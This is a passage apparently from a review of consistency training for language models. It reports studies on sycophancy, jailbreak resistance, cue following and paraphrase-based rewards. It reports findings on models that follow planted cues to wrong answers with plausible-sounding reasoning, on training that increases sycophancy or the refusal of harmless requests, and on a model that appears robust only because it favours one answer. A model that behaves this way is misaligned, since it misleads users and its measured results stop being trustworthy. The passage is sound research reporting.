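Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 this way and tested it on different question sets. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when something in the prompt pointed to it. For suggested answers, this effect fell from 23 percentage points to 3. For eight other kinds of bias absent from the training data, it fell from 43 points to 27 on average. In a control model trained on its own responses to ordinary prompts, the average fell only to 38 points, so some of the improvement came from further training in general.

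The benefit of training a model to ignore suggestions varied widely. The effect of a wrong argument in the prompt fell only from 67 to 59 points, and the tendency to favour an option because of its position barely changed. The model's answers also did not become more stable when questions were reworded. Chua and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each question with GPT-4's help and measured the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if all ten agree. It was 1.01 bits before training, and 1.10 bits afterwards for both the trained model and the control.

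The training reduced how often GPT-3.5 followed a bias to a wrong answer and gave coherent reasoning to support it, which readers find hard to catch. On MMLU, the share of such responses fell from 27.2% to 15.1%. Ordinary accuracy fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5% (the control scored 61.1%), but accuracy on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistakes fell from 52.4% to 45.0%.

At Google DeepMind, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the method to larger models and to *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model complies. They compared it with a second method that trains the model's internal states. If h is the hidden state at token t and layer ℓ, this method minimises the average of

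‖h(with the addition) − h₀(without it)‖²,

where h₀ comes from the model before training. The average covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share.

The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Irpan and colleagues trained separate models to resist suggestions (the first two rows) and jailbreaks (the last two).

| What they measured | Before training | Trained on outputs | Trained on internal states |
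|---|---|---|---|
| Resisted a wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Harmless requests answered | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Gemini improved only slightly at resisting suggestions, as it already resisted most of them. Gemma 3 27B improved from 67.8% to 79.5% when trained on outputs, while its ordinary accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, so better general accuracy can explain little of its gain.

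Training on outputs nearly eliminated the jailbreaks, but the model also refused a quarter more of the harmless requests. Those 105 requests were chosen because they look harmful, so the increase in refusals is probably smaller in everyday use. Irpan and colleagues note that milder settings reduced helpfulness less, and that developers normally add examples of harmless requests to prevent such refusals.

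Irpan and colleagues chose which behaviour the consistency objective would reinforce by training only on harmful requests that the model already refused when asked plainly. They warn that the same method could otherwise make a model consistently unsafe. Ordinary training on responses by an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, also cut the jailbreak success rate to 11.2%, and the trained model still answered 87.5% of the harmless requests. Much of the protection therefore came from examples of good refusals, whichever model had written them. All the Gemini experiments were run with reasoning switched off, so they don't show whether the models' reasoning became more valid.

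### Does the model learn which suggestions to trust?

A model can resist wrong suggestions by judging suggestions better or by ignoring them altogether. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested which of these consistency training teaches Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared four methods: training on outputs, training on hidden states, training on attention, and rewarding the model for choosing the suggested answer as often with the suggestion as without it.

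One test used questions that the models had got wrong without help, and added either the right answer or a different wrong answer as a suggestion. Before training, the models followed both kinds of suggestion more than half the time. After training, they followed both much less often. Across the four methods, the drop in influence for right suggestions ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

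This is unsurprising given the training data. Only 239 of the 1,213 suggestions were correct, and Gemma's saved answer differed from the suggestion in 144 of those cases. In those 144 cases, the output method trained Gemma to reject a correct suggestion, like the model that learns to answer 48 when the user suggests 16.

Gupta and colleagues set a demanding standard, because their suggestions contained no evidence. A model that doesn't know an answer must recognise it when someone names it in order to follow only the right suggestions. Still, the result shows that resistance to wrong suggestions does not imply better judgement. Gupta and colleagues also cite Tang and Khanna's finding that similar training made two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models agree less often with users who suggested the correct answer.

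The protection also depended on where the suggestion appeared. In training, the suggestion always came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt, training on hidden states or attention removed less than a tenth of the harm. Later suggestions are stronger, but position mattered even among suggestions that the original Llama model followed about equally often. For these, training on hidden states removed 82% of the harm when the suggestion came before the answer options and 17% when it came after them.

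Gemma seemed more robust under the reward-based method, but largely because it had come to favour the answer D. It chose D on 54% of questions even without a suggestion, and a model that always answers D appears to resist every suggestion of A, B or C. Under a stricter count that corrected for this preference, the method removed only 18% of the harm from suggestions placed just after the options.

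Training a model against one problem can also reduce another. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, found that training on outputs to resist jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy. But when they trained Gemma-3-27B to stay calm after users repeatedly rejected its answers, the three methods that act on internal states made distressed language more common, while training on outputs nearly eliminated it.

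Consistency training can strengthen bad behaviour that a model already has. According to Gupta and colleagues, Africa and Mani applied it to sycophantic models and found that the models became more sycophantic, significantly so when the training was on hidden states.

### Voting across paraphrases

Majority-vote rewards compare answers to one wording of a question. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses two wordings to make the reward harder to exploit. A separate model rewrites each question. The most common answer to the rewritten version becomes the target for the original, and vice versa.

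If the model usually answers 48 to the original pens problem but 16 to the paraphrase, the original's traces are now rewarded for answering 16 and the paraphrase's traces for answering 48. Swapping the targets doesn't determine which wording produced the right answer. If both wordings lead to the same misreading, both targets are wrong.

Zhang and colleagues trained models on MATH problems. The table shows the models' average accuracy on four test sets of mathematics problems. The model in the third row was trained on both wordings, but each wording had its own vote, so the comparison separates the effect of extra questions from the effect of exchanging answers.

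| Training | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| Vote, original questions | 58.6% | 38.8% |
| Vote, both wordings | 59.8% | 40.0% |
| Exchanged votes | 60.3% | 40.9% |
| True labels | 60.3% | 39.7% |

Exchanged votes did about as well as true labels here. They beat the ordinary vote by about 2 points, but more than half of that gain came from adding the reworded questions, and less than a point came from the exchange itself.

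The exchange also did not reliably prevent collapse. Training stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k, a larger problem set. After training on DAPO-14k, Qwen3-8B scored 78.4% on MATH test problems, compared with 86.6% after training on true labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training was more stable on MATH because its questions allow more varied paraphrases. A variant that took its targets from a slowly updated copy of the model remained stable on both sets.

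Training only on mathematics also improved programming somewhat. On one coding benchmark, Qwen3-8B improved from 23.4% to 30.8% with exchanged votes, but it reached 30.5% with either an ordinary vote or true labels, so little of the gain came from agreement between paraphrases. Llama became worse at following instructions under all three rewards.

These tests measure accuracy on ordinary questions, not whether a model's answers agree when someone rewords a question. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes a related method that directly rewards a model for giving similar responses to paraphrases of the same question, and adds a reward for accuracy when correct answers are available. Without the accuracy reward, the method has the same loophole as majority voting.

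### Changed numbers, names and clauses

Researchers often test the robustness of mathematical reasoning by altering known problems. Changing names or adding an irrelevant clause tests stability, because the answer should stay the same, while changing the numbers tests sensitivity, because the answer usually changes. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes that changing the numbers is a good test of memorisation but also alters the mathematical constraints. A drop in accuracy after such a change might therefore mean that the model had memorised the original problem or that the new arithmetic is harder.

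*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which reordering the premises cut earlier models' accuracy by over 30% and adding a single clause cut it by up to 65%. In the paper's own tests on 100 grade-school problems, only GPT-4o mini collapsed when the researchers added distracting context. The models had more trouble recognising questions they should not answer, especially questions with impossible premises. Reasoning models could also be distracted, though. In an example from *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), OpenAI's o3 tried to use the numbers in an irrelevant sentence.

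Training can improve or worsen performance on altered problems. Pennino et al. (2025), in *From Reasoning to Code*, trained a model with GRPO and tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a collection of altered grade-school problems. On the harder set, accuracy with one worked example in the prompt fell from 58.8% to 20.1% after training. A reward that took length into account reduced the drop. The prompt format may explain part of the drop, because accuracy on the same set without a worked example was only 29.8% before training. The reward did not target consistency, so the experiment shows only that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically make a model more robust.

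The claim that consistent reasoning is more robust needs a more specific test. Researchers would reward one model for consistent reasoning traces and another only for correct answers, until both were equally accurate on unaltered problems. They would then change the names and numbers in those problems, or add irrelevant clauses, and compare the models' accuracy again. No such test appears to have been published.

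Comparing models at equal accuracy matters because the size of a drop in score can mislead. Suppose a model scores 60% on the original problems and 45% on altered ones, and consistency training raises these scores to 90% and 70%. The drop has grown from 15 points to 20, but the score on altered problems has risen from 75% to 78% of the score on the originals. If a model trained on true answers also scores 90% and 70%, consistency training has added nothing to robustness beyond the gain in accuracy.

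For traces checked by a solver, the closest evidence is how Hu and colleagues' models did on unfamiliar tax-law questions. The results were mixed, and the largest gain in accuracy came with almost no change in the share of steps the solver could verify.
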